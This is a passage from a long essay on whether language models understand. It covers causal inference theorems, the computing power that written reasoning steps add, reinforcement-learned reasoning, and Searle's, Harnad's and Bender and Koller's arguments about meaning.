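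The theorem also doesn't rule out a lucky or well-prepared guess. Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading it as a proof that causal inference is impossible, because modest assumptions often make up for what the data lack. If we assume in the barometer example that pressure drives both the needle and the storm, past readings of all three are enough to work out the chance of a storm if someone pushed the needle down, without anyone having to touch it. We look up how often storms came at each pressure with the needle down, weight the two frequencies by how often each pressure occurs, and get 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.45. A learner whose inductive bias, meaning the kind of rule it tends to settle on when several fit, happened to favour the right causal picture would reach the right answer the same way, but it couldn't find out from those readings that it was right.

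None of this shows that a language model understands causes. A library also contains reports of experiments, and a model might repeat that barometers don't cause storms much as a child repeats that faulty wiring caused the fire. Pearl suspected something like this in 2023, after ChatGPT correctly explained why a prisoner facing two soldiers would have died even if one of them had held his fire. Pearl said ChatGPT had no causal model to fit new knowledge into and would have to start from scratch on a problem about inoculations with the same structure. Researchers can test this prediction about its behaviour, for instance by having a model apply a change to a problem and then undo it, as *Better Think Thrice* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does.

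### Learning to experiment by watching

Text could also teach a model how to find causes for itself. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues tested this in *Passive Learning of Active Causal Strategies in Agents and Language Models* (2023). They recorded an expert that experimented on a small system of linked variables to find out which influenced which, then used the results to push one variable as high as possible. They trained an agent only to imitate the recordings, so during training it never got to choose an action and see the effect.

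Lampinen and colleagues then let the agent act on new systems, some with causal links that had never appeared in the recordings. The agent experimented, found the links and used them. They also gave a language model, trained only to predict text, a few written examples of such experimenting with explanations, and it too could apply the strategy to new cases.

This doesn't conflict with the causal hierarchy theorem, because the recordings included the expert's interventions and the agent could intervene for itself after training. But it does undermine the idea that a passively trained model can never get beyond the level of seeing. A student can learn from a book how to run a controlled trial. However, the systems in these experiments were small and tidy, and an expert had already worked out how to experiment on them, so the results don't show that a model could design a good experiment in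 a field where people don't know how to.

### Coping with change

Pearl's critics have argued that a language model could acquire causal knowledge. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that some systems must have acquired it, regardless of how they were built.

Richens and Everitt consider an agent whose score depends on its decision and on the state of the world. The agent's *regret* is how far its average score falls below that of the best possible policy. Someone then changes the world, for example by fixing a variable at some value, and the agent has to decide again without practice in the new conditions. They show that if the agent has no regret under any such change, an outsider who sees only its decisions can reconstruct the causal structure of everything that affects the score, along with the probabilities. If the agent has a little regret,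 the outsider gets an approximate model, which may lack some weak causal links. The model's errors grow in proportion to the regret when the regret is small.

We can learn what an agent knows about causes from its decisions alone, by mixing two changes and finding the point at which its decision switches. Imagine a forecaster who can't see the instruments and earns a point for correctly calling "storm" or "clear". We announce that we will force the needle down with probability *q*, and will otherwise make a storm happen. A forecaster who knows that the needle doesn't affect the weather puts the chance of a storm at 0.45*q* + (1 − *q*). This equals one half when *q* is 10/11 (about 0.91), so the forecaster says "storm" below that point and "clear" above it. From the switching point alone, we can recover 0.45, the forecaster's estimate of the chance of a storm when the needle is forced down.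 A forecaster who thought that a falling needle causes storms would say "storm" whatever the value of *q*, and would lose points when *q* was close to 1. The proof uses many such mixtures to identify the causes of the score, then the causes of those causes.

The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The agent's decision does not affect the parts of the world that determine its score. This is true of a weather forecaster but not of a robot.
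- The best decision depends on how the world behaves. Otherwise an agent could do well and know nothing.
- The agent does well under every mixture of *local* interventions on every variable in the environment, including variables it can't observe. A local intervention changes a variable's value by a rule that ignores the other variables, for example by fixing it or adding a constant.
- Someone tells the agent what has changed.

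There are also some exceptional worlds, with probability zero, in which a variable's effects on the score cancel out exactly.

The argument depends most on the third assumption, which no real system is known to meet. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to have learned part of the causal model. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. The doctor can't experiment on them to learn the new pattern of symptoms, and so has to know how treatment, disease and symptoms are related. A medical AI that did the job equally well would have to know this too.

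The theorem shows how much causal knowledge an agent needs to choose well under every intervention. The agent only has to pick the best option for a single score, yet its choices determine the causal relations among variables it never sees. Those relations in turn determine the best choice for any other score in the same world. Lake and colleagues found that the *Frostbite* network lacked this flexibility. A sceptic might call the theorem nearly circular, because an agent that chooses well under every intervention plainly knows about interventions. The objection has some force, but the amount of knowledge required isn't obvious beforehand.

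*Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model*, a commentary on the Alignment Forum, raises two further objections. One is that real agents have to discover through their senses that something has changed, whereas the theorem's agent is told. Richens and Everitt reply that an agent that copes without being told could also cope when told, by ignoring the message, so it must have the same knowledge as the theorem's agent.

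The other objection, which is harder to answer, is that the theorem concerns behaviour, and behaviour alone doesn't show that the agent contains a causal model that it consults. A vast table like LOOK-UP, the table of falling distances, but with the right decision for every possible change, would satisfy the theorem as well as EQUATION-style calculation would. Richens and Everitt claim only that the agent's policy holds the same information as a causal model. Still, the possible mixtures are endless, so no finite table could list them separately, and anything that covered them would need a more compact way of producing its answers.

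This makes the opposition between intuition and causal models in the dispute with Hinton less stark. If a trained network coped with enough changes, it would have the information in a causal model, even if nobody had put one there and it answered without visible reasoning. Richens and Everitt make the strong claim that there is "no robust control without 'understanding'". But the theorem doesn't establish whether any given language model copes that well.

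### From new conditions to new goals

Researchers have since removed several of the assumptions. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions affect their surroundings, such as a robot that moves around an industrial plant and transforms products.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, ask what an agent must know to pursue many different goals in a world that stays the same. Suppose a certain action by a repair robot works with probability 0.3. We offer the robot a choice between two goals for its next hundred attempts, to succeed at most *k* times or to succeed more than *k* times. A competent robot will change its choice when *k* is near 30, which gives away the probability. In general, if *P* is the true probability that an action leads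 from one state to another, the outsider's estimate *P̂* satisfies

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))],

where *n* is the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle and δ is the largest fraction by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible. With *P* = 0.3, *n* = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07. Longer goals force the agent to know its world more precisely. An agent that looks only one step ahead can be perfect at its task while its choices reveal nothing about these probabilities.

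Richens and colleagues also tried this on trained agents in an artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed some goals completely, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the average error of the reconstructed model still shrank roughly as 1/√*n*.

These agents need less causal knowledge than the ones in the 2024 theorem. If two variables change together at each step, an agent can plan for any goal without knowing which drives the other, as long as nobody tampers with the world. For instance, it could treat the needle and the pressure as a single variable unless someone might hold the needle still. How much causal knowledge a system needs therefore depends on what situations we want it to handle.

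The 2026 results assume conditions closer to those of real systems. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, assumes only that the agent does well on average, and allows it to act partly at random. Its choices still reveal the effects of its actions, but they don't generally reveal counterfactuals, even if the agent is perfect, unless each action has a single certain outcome. When the agent sees only part of its world, Nayebi proves the weaker result that its memory must distinguish situations that require different predictions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) also covers agents that randomise, and finds that the model one can extract from them is less accurate. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers agents that must infer the structure of their surroundings.

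Nayebi cautions that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish between situations that its goals never test. A system might have excellent causal knowledge of the circumstances its training covered and none just outside them.

### Understanding without causes

The most serious philosophical objection is that some understanding has nothing to do with causes. Mathematicians understand why the square root of two is not a fraction, even though nobody can intervene on the number two. If that is right, understanding can't require a causal model.

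Empirical subjects have similar cases. In the eighteenth century, Leonhard Euler showed that no one could walk through the town of Königsberg and cross each of its seven bridges exactly once. A walker who passes through a land area enters by one bridge and leaves by another, so only the areas where the walk starts and ends can have an odd number of bridges. Königsberg had four areas with an odd number. This explains why every attempt to make the walk failed, but it would be strange to say that the number four caused the failures.

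Defenders of the causal view can reply that understanding Euler's argument still means knowing what depends on what. If the town had pulled down any one of the bridges, only two areas would have had an odd number of bridges, and the walk would have been possible. Woodward himself allowed for such explanations. For example, physicists can show that the stability of planetary orbits depends on space having three dimensions. Nobody can change the number of dimensions, but the explanation still shows what would be different if there were not three.

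Pure mathematics is less straightforward, because we can't sensibly ask what would follow if two were some other number. But we can ask whether a proof about two still works for another number. The usual proof that √2 is irrational supposes that it equals a fraction *p*/*q* in lowest terms, so that *p*² = 2*q*². Then *p*² is even, so *p* is even, and it follows that *q* is even too, which contradicts the supposition. The same argument works for √3, because a number whose square is divisible by 3 is itself divisible by 3. It fails for √4, which is 2, because a number whose square is divisible by 4 need not be divisible by 4 itself, and 2 is an example. Someone who understands the proof can point to the step that fails, which someone who has only memorised it may not see.

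I find this reply convincing, but it broadens the requirement from a causal model to a model of dependence, of which a causal model is one kind. In mathematics, the causal hierarchy theorem is then no longer an obstacle for a system that has only read about the subject, because one can find out whether the proof still works with 4 in place of 2 by going through the steps, without intervening in the world.

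## The case that step-by-step reasoning supplies what intuition lacks

Checking a proof for the step that fails is slow thinking, and so is adding one to a supposed biggest number. Many researchers believe that a language model does only fast thinking when it answers immediately, and that a chain of thought adds slow thinking. They can accept everything Hinton says about features and still hold that a good sense of what comes next isn't enough when a conclusion depends on a long series of earlier ones.

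### Bengio and Chollet on what was missing

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun, made this case in a 2019 lecture, *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning*. System 1 and System 2 are Kahneman's names for fast and slow thinking. Bengio thought neural networks had become good at what people do quickly and unconsciously, such as recognising a face, but not at what people do deliberately and can put into words. He wanted networks to learn to reason, without a return to the hand-written rules that Dreyfus had attacked.

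Bengio's proposal starts from the fact that people can think about only a few things at once. In *The Consciousness Prior* (2017), he suggested that a network should use attention to pick a few abstract variables out of the many it computes, and work with those before picking others. The thought that a dropped ball will fall involves very few variables, yet the prediction is nearly always right. Bengio also expected such variables to help when the world changes. Someone who puts on sunglasses changes the brightness of everything in view but has to revise only one belief. This resembles Pearl's account, in which an intervention changes one part of a causal model and leaves the rest alone.

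The AI researcher François Chollet distinguishes two types of abstraction. In type 1, we group things by how similar they are on a continuous scale, as when we recognise a handwritten 7 because it looks like other 7s. In type 2, we look for an exact match of structure, as when a programmer notices that two pieces of code do the same thing to different data. Near misses are fine in type 1 but not in type 2, where one wrong symbol may make a program fail every time.

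Chollet considers transformers good at type 1 thinking (intuition) and weak at type 2 (step-by-step reasoning). He thinks intelligence needs both, because a step-by-step search has too many branches unless intuition narrows them. A chess player, for example, sees two or three promising moves and calculates only those. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did well on the grid puzzles that Chollet had designed to resist memorisation. He suggested that it was searching through possible chains of thought, each a sort of program in ordinary language.

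If written steps add slow thinking, they should help most on problems where people need to think slowly, and they mostly do. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a research survey, describes an analysis of 20 benchmarks in which chain-of-thought prompting brought large gains mainly in mathematics and symbolic logic. On other subjects the gains were much smaller, and some were negative. Another study took tasks on which people do worse when they deliberate, and found that language models also did worse on them when they reasoned step by step.

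### Following five cups

Five cups stand in a row, ABCDE. Someone swaps the cups in positions 1 and 2, which gives BACDE. Swapping positions 2 and 5 then gives BECDA, and swapping 1 and 3 gives CEBDA. Anyone who can see the current row can do the next swap without effort, even the thousandth, if they have written down the row after the 999th. Without notes, they have to take the whole list of swaps into account, and the order matters. If the first two swaps had been made in the opposite order, the row after them would have been EACDB instead of BECDA.

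A transformer that has to name the final row immediately is like someone working without notes. If its top layer works out the row after one swap, it has no layers left to apply the next swap. Once it has written "BACDE", the next pass can start from that result with every layer available, as with the product in the problem about the ship's water. Pan and colleagues describe iteration heads, which are attention operations that develop in models trained to write steps. These heads fetch the latest written result so that the model can update it.

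The same difficulty appears in real language models with as few as two steps. To name the mother of the composer of *The Magic Flute*, a model has to find Mozart and then his mother. According to Pan and colleagues, experiments on such questions show that earlier layers tend to find the first result and later layers use it. Many wrong answers arise because the first result appears too late. Researchers could correct such errors by copying the network's activity from a later layer back into an earlier one, which gave the model more layers to work with, much as writing down "Mozart" does.

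A single pass can contain a short series of steps between question and answer, so the comparison with human intuition is less exact than it first looks.

### How much power written steps add

Computer scientists have made the limit on a single pass precise by asking what a transformer could compute with the best possible weights. The answer depends on how the number of written steps grows with the length of the input, *n*. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) works out the main cases. The table below includes figures for an input of 1,000 tokens, ignoring constant factors.

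| Written steps | With 1,000 input tokens | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in a small class called TC⁰ |
| Logarithmic | About 10 | At most the problems solvable with a logarithmic amount of memory |
| Linear | About 1,000 | Every problem that requires tracking one of a fixed number of states, including the cups |
| Polynomial | 1,000,000 if quadratic | Exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

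TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, gates that take majority votes, and a size that grows no faster than a power of the input length *n*. A few written steps add little to what TC⁰ already covers. Merrill and Sabharwal could not name a concrete problem for which a logarithmic number of steps would help.

Their proof compares a transformer with a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols one at a time on a tape. The transformer writes one token for each step of the machine, recording what the machine did. To find the symbol now under the machine's reading head, it adds up the recorded movements to locate the head, then uses attention to look up what the machine last wrote there. If TIME(*t*) is the set of problems a Turing machine can solve in about *t* steps, and CoT(*t*) is the set a transformer can solve with *t* written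 tokens, then, apart from logarithmic factors,

TIME(*t*) ⊆ CoT(*t*) ⊆ TIME(*t*² + *n*²).

The squares arise because each new token can draw on all the earlier ones, which takes the machine longer and longer to imitate.

These results assume that the precision of the network's numbers grows with the logarithm of the text's length. The construction also needs a slightly more general version of a standard rescaling operation, and idealised attention that divides its weight equally among the best matches and ignores everything else. Real transformers differ slightly from this. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the field, finds that essentially all known results for transformers without written steps place them inside TC⁰, and that with unlimited steps they can imitate any Turing machine.

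### Is the limit proved?

Nobody has proved that the cups are beyond a transformer without written steps. What Merrill and Sabharwal use is the conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, a class of problems for circuits whose number of layers may grow with the logarithm of the input. In 1989 David Barrington showed that tracking rearrangements of five items is as hard as any problem in NC¹. If the two classes turned out to be equal, circuits of fixed depth could follow the cups after all. (The limits on logarithmic steps depend on similar conjectures about memory and time.)

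The conjecture was still open in November 2026, when *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) relied on it. Mathematicians know very little about which problems TC⁰ circuits can't solve. According to *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026), they have no strong lower bounds even for TC⁰ circuits with three layers.

Conjectures of this kind are less certain than they used to be. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long certain logic problems take. On 23 November, both companies published proofs of another standard conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the still-open conjecture P ≠ NP. The belief about TC⁰ could also turn out to be true or false.

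The general claim that written steps add power no longer depends on it. In *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) proved that a transformer can solve strictly more problems when given slightly more steps, as long as the number of steps is at least linear in the input length *n*. For example, about *n*^1.01 steps are enough to solve some problems that no transformer can solve in a number of steps proportional to *n*, and therefore none can solve without steps. Combining the inclusions above with a classical theorem about Turing machines gives only a crude version of this result, which separates *t* steps from *t*⁹. Le and colleagues sharpened it by padding the inputs with meaningless symbols. Padding makes the input longer without adding work, so the same number of steps is smaller relative to the input's length.

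What remains a conjecture is that tracking five cups is one of the problems for which a transformer needs written steps.

### From theorem to practice

Even if the conjecture is true, it does little to explain why a real model loses track of the cups after twenty swaps. A network could combine the swaps in parallel instead of applying them one by one. It would combine the first with the second, the third with the fourth and so on, all at the same time, and then keep combining the results in pairs. Each round halves the number of rearrangements left, so 20 rounds are enough for about a million swaps. If a round took two layers, a model with 40 layers could in principle handle that many swaps in a single pass, but not more.

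When a model fails after twenty swaps, it is therefore probably because it hasn't learned this method, not because it has reached the limit set by the theorem. *Learning to Read Events* makes the same point more cautiously, saying that the theoretical limit doesn't establish why models make errors on inputs of ordinary length. Writing out the steps helps in practice because the model only has to learn how to do one swap, which is much easier to learn.

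Models' depth of computation has not grown much. 凤凰网's *OpenAI首席科学家回应“AI推理不透明”争议* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that the company's most advanced models have less than twice the depth of GPT-4, which came out in 2023. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, so most of its additional sequential computation must come from the text. The same report describes claims that OpenAI was testing "recurrent depth", in which a model runs the same layers repeatedly before it writes anything. This would also add steps, but without producing text that people could read.

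### Joining facts learned separately

Written steps might also help a model combine pieces of knowledge that never appeared together in its training data. *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?* (Yin and Wang, 2025), presented at the machine learning conference ICLR, tested this with small transformers trained from scratch on an invented graph of letters. Each letter's value determined the next letter's value. For example, B might always be A plus 1, and C might always be B plus 2. The training data contained only short fragments of each chain, mixed with irrelevant letters that had random values. In the test, the transformers had to produce a whole chain of up to 15 links.

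The transformers almost always failed when given only the starting letter and its value. When Yin and Wang added one worked example to the prompt, such as A = 100, B = 101, C = 103, and asked the transformers to continue from A = 105, accuracy rose sharply. More examples did not raise accuracy further and sometimes lowered it. The transformers also needed at least two layers and fragments at least 0.3 times as long as the full chain.

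The example supplied the order of the letters, which the transformers lacked. Even without an example, they could compute the right value for the next letter if given the correct chain so far. They had never seen the complete chain in training, so copying it and filling in new values was a real achievement, but they had not worked out the order themselves.

Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025), in *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, had more success by putting written steps into the training data instead of worked examples into the prompt. Their transformers learned isolated facts about 1,000 invented entities, such as "Alice works at this company" and "this company has its headquarters in that city". They were also trained on questions that combined such facts, but only for 90% of the entities. They were then tested on combined questions about the other 10%. Transformers trained to give just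 the answer got none of these questions right, while those trained to name the company and the city as intermediate steps got all of them right.

This is strong evidence that writing out steps can make separate facts usable in new cases, which is one of the usual marks of understanding. Both groups learned the same facts and answered the practised questions perfectly, but only the group that wrote the steps learned a procedure that also worked for entities it hadn't practised on.

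### Finding the cups inside a network

A transformer might still give the right order of cups without tracking them. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) checked for this by examining the insides of models in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*. One of their tasks used the 60 arrangements of five items that an even number of swaps can produce, which in theory is as hard as the cups. They trained small models on sequences of up to 100 moves, with up to a million sequences of each length.

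Transformers that had to track the moves without writing down the state got worse as the sequences grew, but those that wrote the state after each move learned every length. Blank "pause" tokens, which give a model extra time, did not help with longer sequences. This makes sense because a blank token carries no result from the top of the network back to the bottom.

Zhang and colleagues then trained models on sequences that used only one group of moves at a time and tested them on sequences that mixed the groups. The transformers that wrote out their steps still got everything right. An older kind of network, the LSTM, had also mastered the original sequences but failed this test.

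To find the components responsible, the researchers replaced the activity of one component at a time with its activity on a different sequence, and measured how far the answer moved towards the other sequence's answer. The largest effects came mostly from neurons in the later layers. Each arrangement of the items activated nearly the same set of neurons regardless of the moves that had led to it, and different arrangements activated different sets. The transformers had therefore learned to represent the current arrangement and how each move changes it, which is a very simple world model. They could learn this even when the training data skipped some steps or contained errors.

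The experiment shows that transformers can use written steps to do what such steps make possible in theory. But Zhang and colleagues trained the models on the correct state after every move, and no one can supply the correct steps for an unsolved mathematical problem.

### How reinforcement learning shapes the steps

Reasoning models get around this because their training rewards correct answers and leaves the model to find steps that lead to them. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published an unusually clear example in January 2025. It took a language model trained to predict text and rewarded it only for correct answers and for following a required format, without showing it any worked solutions at this stage. During this training, the model, called R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to more than 70% accuracy on problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Its chains of thought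 grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it increasingly re-examined earlier steps.

A long chain of thought is useful only if later steps can go back and correct earlier ones. If each step is right 99% of the time and nothing catches the errors, a chain of 100 steps is right only about 37% of the time.

This kind of training needs some correct answers to reinforce. Suppose an untrained model gets each step of a problem right half the time. It will solve a two-step problem in one attempt out of four, which is plenty. But it will solve a 20-step problem only about once in a million attempts, so if all the problems are that long, it will hardly ever earn a reward. If it first practises on short problems until it gets each step right 95% of the time, it will solve about 36% of the 20-step problems. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) proves mathematically that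 rewarding only the final answer can lead transformers to reason, but also that the right training data are essential.

Some researchers doubt that reinforcement learning creates new abilities. Yang Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that, given very many attempts at each problem, the original language models solved at least as many problems as the versions trained by reinforcement learning. This suggests that the training mostly made models more reliable at choosing good reasoning paths that they could already find occasionally. That reliability still matters, because a student who proves a theorem once in 200 attempts and can't tell which attempt succeeded understands the proof less well than one who proves it every time. The result concerned particular models from 2025, and longer training on other problems might add more.

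Quanta Magazine asked Sébastien Bubeck whether OpenAI's model had outside help in solving the unit distance problem, for instance from Lean, a program that checks proofs. Bubeck said that it had not and that the model reasons as a human would, adding that people don't use Lean when they reason either. So the model did the slow part of the work in its own text, with no conventional program to guide the search or reject bad steps. This counts against the idea that a language model can only guess while other software does the reasoning.

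It is weaker evidence that the reasoning resembled a person's. Bubeck said anyone could look at the chain of thought, but OpenAI had released a summary of it that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another model. Even the original chain of thought might not match the computation that produced it.

### Power and its use

The theorems show what a transformer could do with the right weights, but they don't show that training will find those weights. For example, Pengmei and colleagues tested transformers on finding the one entity that met several conditions. With two conditions, the transformers trained on written steps wrote the expected steps for 93% of the unseen cases but named the right entity in only 1%. They had room to work out the answer and mostly correct steps to work from, but they hadn't learned how to use them.

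A model can also use extra computation for something other than reasoning. Someone can open a safe by trying all 1,000 combinations, step by step, without knowing anything about locks. Written steps might allow a similar search, or they might mainly help the model recall something like the answer, as Kambhampati suspects. We can rule out both in Zhang and colleagues' small transformers, because the neurons track the state that the task is about. The evidence for large reasoning models is less direct. Their success on new problems makes plain recall unlikely in those cases, but we can't tell from it how much was trial and error.

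Correct reasoning may not amount to understanding. Many children can do long division without knowing why it works. If they forget a step, they can't reconstruct it, and they can't adapt the method to a new kind of number. Someone who defends step-by-step reasoning therefore has to add that a reasoner shows understanding by choosing the steps and noticing when one doesn't make sense.

In a language model, though, the same network that produces fast answers also chooses the steps, and it predicts each token of the chain of thought much as it would predict any other token. Its slow thinking is arguably just fast thinking repeated many times, but it is hard to see what else reasoning could be made of. Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) describes a tortoise that accepts the premises of an argument but won't accept the conclusion until Achilles adds a premise saying that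 it follows. The tortoise then asks for another premise to justify that one, and the demands never end. Anyone who reasons has to see at some point, without further argument, that a step is good. If so, the fact that each of a language model's steps is a fast judgement is no objection to it. The quality of its reasoning depends on how good those judgements are and whether later ones catch the mistakes.

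## The case that processing text is never enough

Hinton, Pearl and Bengio disagree about what kind of processing makes a system understand. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that running a program is never enough by itself. Others have reached a similar conclusion about systems that learn only from text. If they are right, a language model could answer every question about barometers correctly, and even contain a good causal model of a barometer, without understanding anything about them.

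### Searle's Chinese room

Around that time, Roger Schank's group at Yale had programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Schank's programs could work out, without being told, that he didn't eat it. Some researchers held that a program like this literally understood the story.

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, examined this claim by imagining himself in the program's place. He sits in a locked room with piles of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and rules in English for matching symbols with other symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in more symbols, and he follows the rules and passes some back. Unknown to him, the symbols coming in are stories and questions, and those going out are answers as good as a native speaker's. His argument runs:

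1. A program consists of rules for manipulating symbols according to their shapes.
2. A person could follow any such rules without understanding what the symbols mean.
3. So running a program is never enough, by itself, for understanding.

A transformer does arithmetic on vectors instead of matching shapes, but this makes no difference to the argument, because Searle could do the arithmetic with pencil and paper.

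Searle's conclusion applies to programs, not to machines in general. He thought that brains are machines and that they understand because of their particular biology. He said that something made of other materials might have the same power, just as something other than chlorophyll might support photosynthesis. He didn't explain what about brains produces understanding, which he considered an empirical question.

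Many people reply that the man is only one component, like the processor in a computer, and that the whole system of man, rules and notes may understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do everything in his head, so that the whole system would be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

But a part can have properties that the whole lacks, so the man's ignorance doesn't prove that nothing in him understands Chinese. Searle replied that the Chinese part of the man would know only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". He also argued that if we say this part understands because it takes in and puts out the right symbols, we have no principled way to deny understanding to a stomach, which can also be described as processing information. A defender can point out that stomachs don't answer questions about hamburgers,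 but Searle disputes that good answers are a sign of understanding. The systems reply exposes a gap in his argument but doesn't give us a reason to think that the system understands.

Daniel Dennett, a philosopher who believed that machines could understand, objected that the story persuades us by making us picture a simple program. If a language model uses a trillion connections for each token, it does about two trillion additions and multiplications. Doing one operation a second, the man would need more than 60,000 years to produce a single token. Our intuitions about someone shuffling papers in a room are a poor guide to a process of that size.

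The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland made a related point in 1990. Waving a magnet in a dark room produces electromagnetic waves, which is what light is, but at a frequency far too low to see. The darkness doesn't show that light can't be an electromagnetic wave. Likewise, our failure to notice understanding in the Chinese room is only weak evidence that symbol manipulation can't produce it.

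### Harnad's dictionary

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad agreed with Searle, and in 1990 he asked what a computer's symbols would need in order to mean something. Suppose you had to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. You look up one symbol and find several others, and when you look those up you find more. Scholars have deciphered ancient languages in roughly this way, but they already had a first language and knew a lot about the world. Harnad thought that nobody could learn a first language like this. His *symbol grounding problem* can be put as an argument:

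1. A purely symbolic system connects its symbols only to other symbols.
2. Connections among symbols don't give any of them a meaning unless some already have one.
3. So the system's symbols have no meaning of their own, only the meaning that people read into them.

Harnad's solution was to connect some symbols to the senses. A system that has learned to pick out horses and stripes by sight can learn from words alone that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and recognise the first zebra it sees. Harnad and colleagues later found that about 1% of the words in a dictionary are enough to define all the rest, so a system might need to connect only a small share of its words directly to the senses.

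He aimed the argument at programs built from explicit symbols and hoped that neural networks would supply the missing connection to the senses. But *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) points out that a network trained only on text seems to be in the same position as the dictionary reader, since its vectors record how words relate to other words.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training models on images as well as text, which is now common, only ties one internal representation to another, even though it looks like what Harnad asked for. We would still have to explain why the representation of a horse picture is about horses. Harnad himself wrote that a camera's image doesn't mean the thing it shows.

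Searle had made a similar objection to robots. He imagined the man inside a robot's head, with some of the incoming symbols coming from a television camera and some of the outgoing ones moving the robot's legs. The man knows none of this and still only follows rules. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) summarises his view of cameras and microphones as "just more Chinese".

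Still, the robot differs importantly from the original room because hamburgers now cause some of its symbols, and those symbols guide what it does with hamburgers. Perhaps a symbol that plays this role stands for hamburgers, whether or not the man knows it. Searle thought that anyone who says so has conceded that understanding takes more than a program. He was right, but that concession leaves open whether a robot could understand.

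### The octopus on the cable

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied this line of thought to language models in 2020. In their story, two English speakers live on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus, which has never seen either island, taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders itself.

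The octopus manages small talk. When the islander describes a catapult she has built for coconuts, it can call this a great idea, because her friend used to say such things. But one day an angry bear chases her, and she asks how she could defend herself with some sticks. The octopus can't help, because it has never connected "bear" or "stick" with anything. Bender and Koller's reasoning is:

1. Meaning is a relation between words and what a speaker uses them to communicate, which usually concerns things outside language.
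2. A system trained only on text receives only the words.
3. So it has no way of learning what they mean.

This argument included a prediction about how language models would behave. According to *To Dissect an Octopus*, Bender and Koller gave GPT-2, a language model from 2019, several prompts about the bear attack and some simple arithmetic, and it produced nothing correct or useful. But by 2023, Coelho Mollo and Millière had observed that language models often gave plausible replies to questions about coconut catapults, so the prediction failed.

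The octopus might still have failed, because it had heard only two people talking, whereas language models have read a great deal about bears. *To Dissect an Octopus* argues that Bender and Koller meant their cases as illustrations, not tests. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an octopus so clever that the islanders never notice anything wrong. Many people still feel that its messages mean nothing to it. The argument then depends on whether text carries enough information about what lies outside it, rather than on the octopus making a mistake.

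Programmers often publish code with tests that state what output the code should give. Bender and Koller conceded that a system might learn something about the meaning of a programming language from such text, but only if its designers had equipped it to recognise the tests as tests. Language models have since learned to predict the output of programs without special equipment of that kind, which suggests that the condition was too strict.

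### Can training supply the connection?

Coelho Mollo and Millière think a text-only model can have states that represent things in the world. On their account, a state represents something if it carries information about that thing, however indirectly, and if the system has the state because carrying that information helped the system succeed. This history of success gives the state the function of representing.

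Text can supply the information because people write about things they have seen and handled. Writing in 2026, Coelho Mollo and Millière note that people also depend on long chains of testimony and instruments to learn about quarks or ancient cities. A history of success can come from the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. For instance, training might preserve a network state that distinguishes radioactive metals from others because that state leads to true answers about uranium. The truth of those answers depends on uranium itself. More tentatively, Coelho Mollo and Millière think predicting text alone may sometimes be enough. A model trained to predict legal moves in a board game, for example, may come to track the position on the board because that improves its predictions.

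One surprising consequence is that a model doesn't need a camera or a body, and may not benefit from having them. If engineers attach a language model that is already trained to a robot to translate commands, the model's internal states don't come to represent anything new. Recent models such as Google's Gemini Robotics differ because they train on images, language and movements together. Training preserves some of their internal states because those states help the robot act successfully.

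In a comment on the 2026 piece, Wolfgang Stegemann objects that a thermometer's reading also correlates with temperature, yet the thermometer understands nothing. Another commenter, Wojciech Kryszak, adds that engineers tune ordinary industrial controllers until they work, so those controllers have a history of success too. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept both points, because they say a system can represent something without understanding it. If they are right, Harnad's conclusion fails for some language models, but showing that those models understand would take a further argument.

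Harnad rejects even that much, arguing that words can pass on meaning only to someone who has already grounded enough other words in direct experience.

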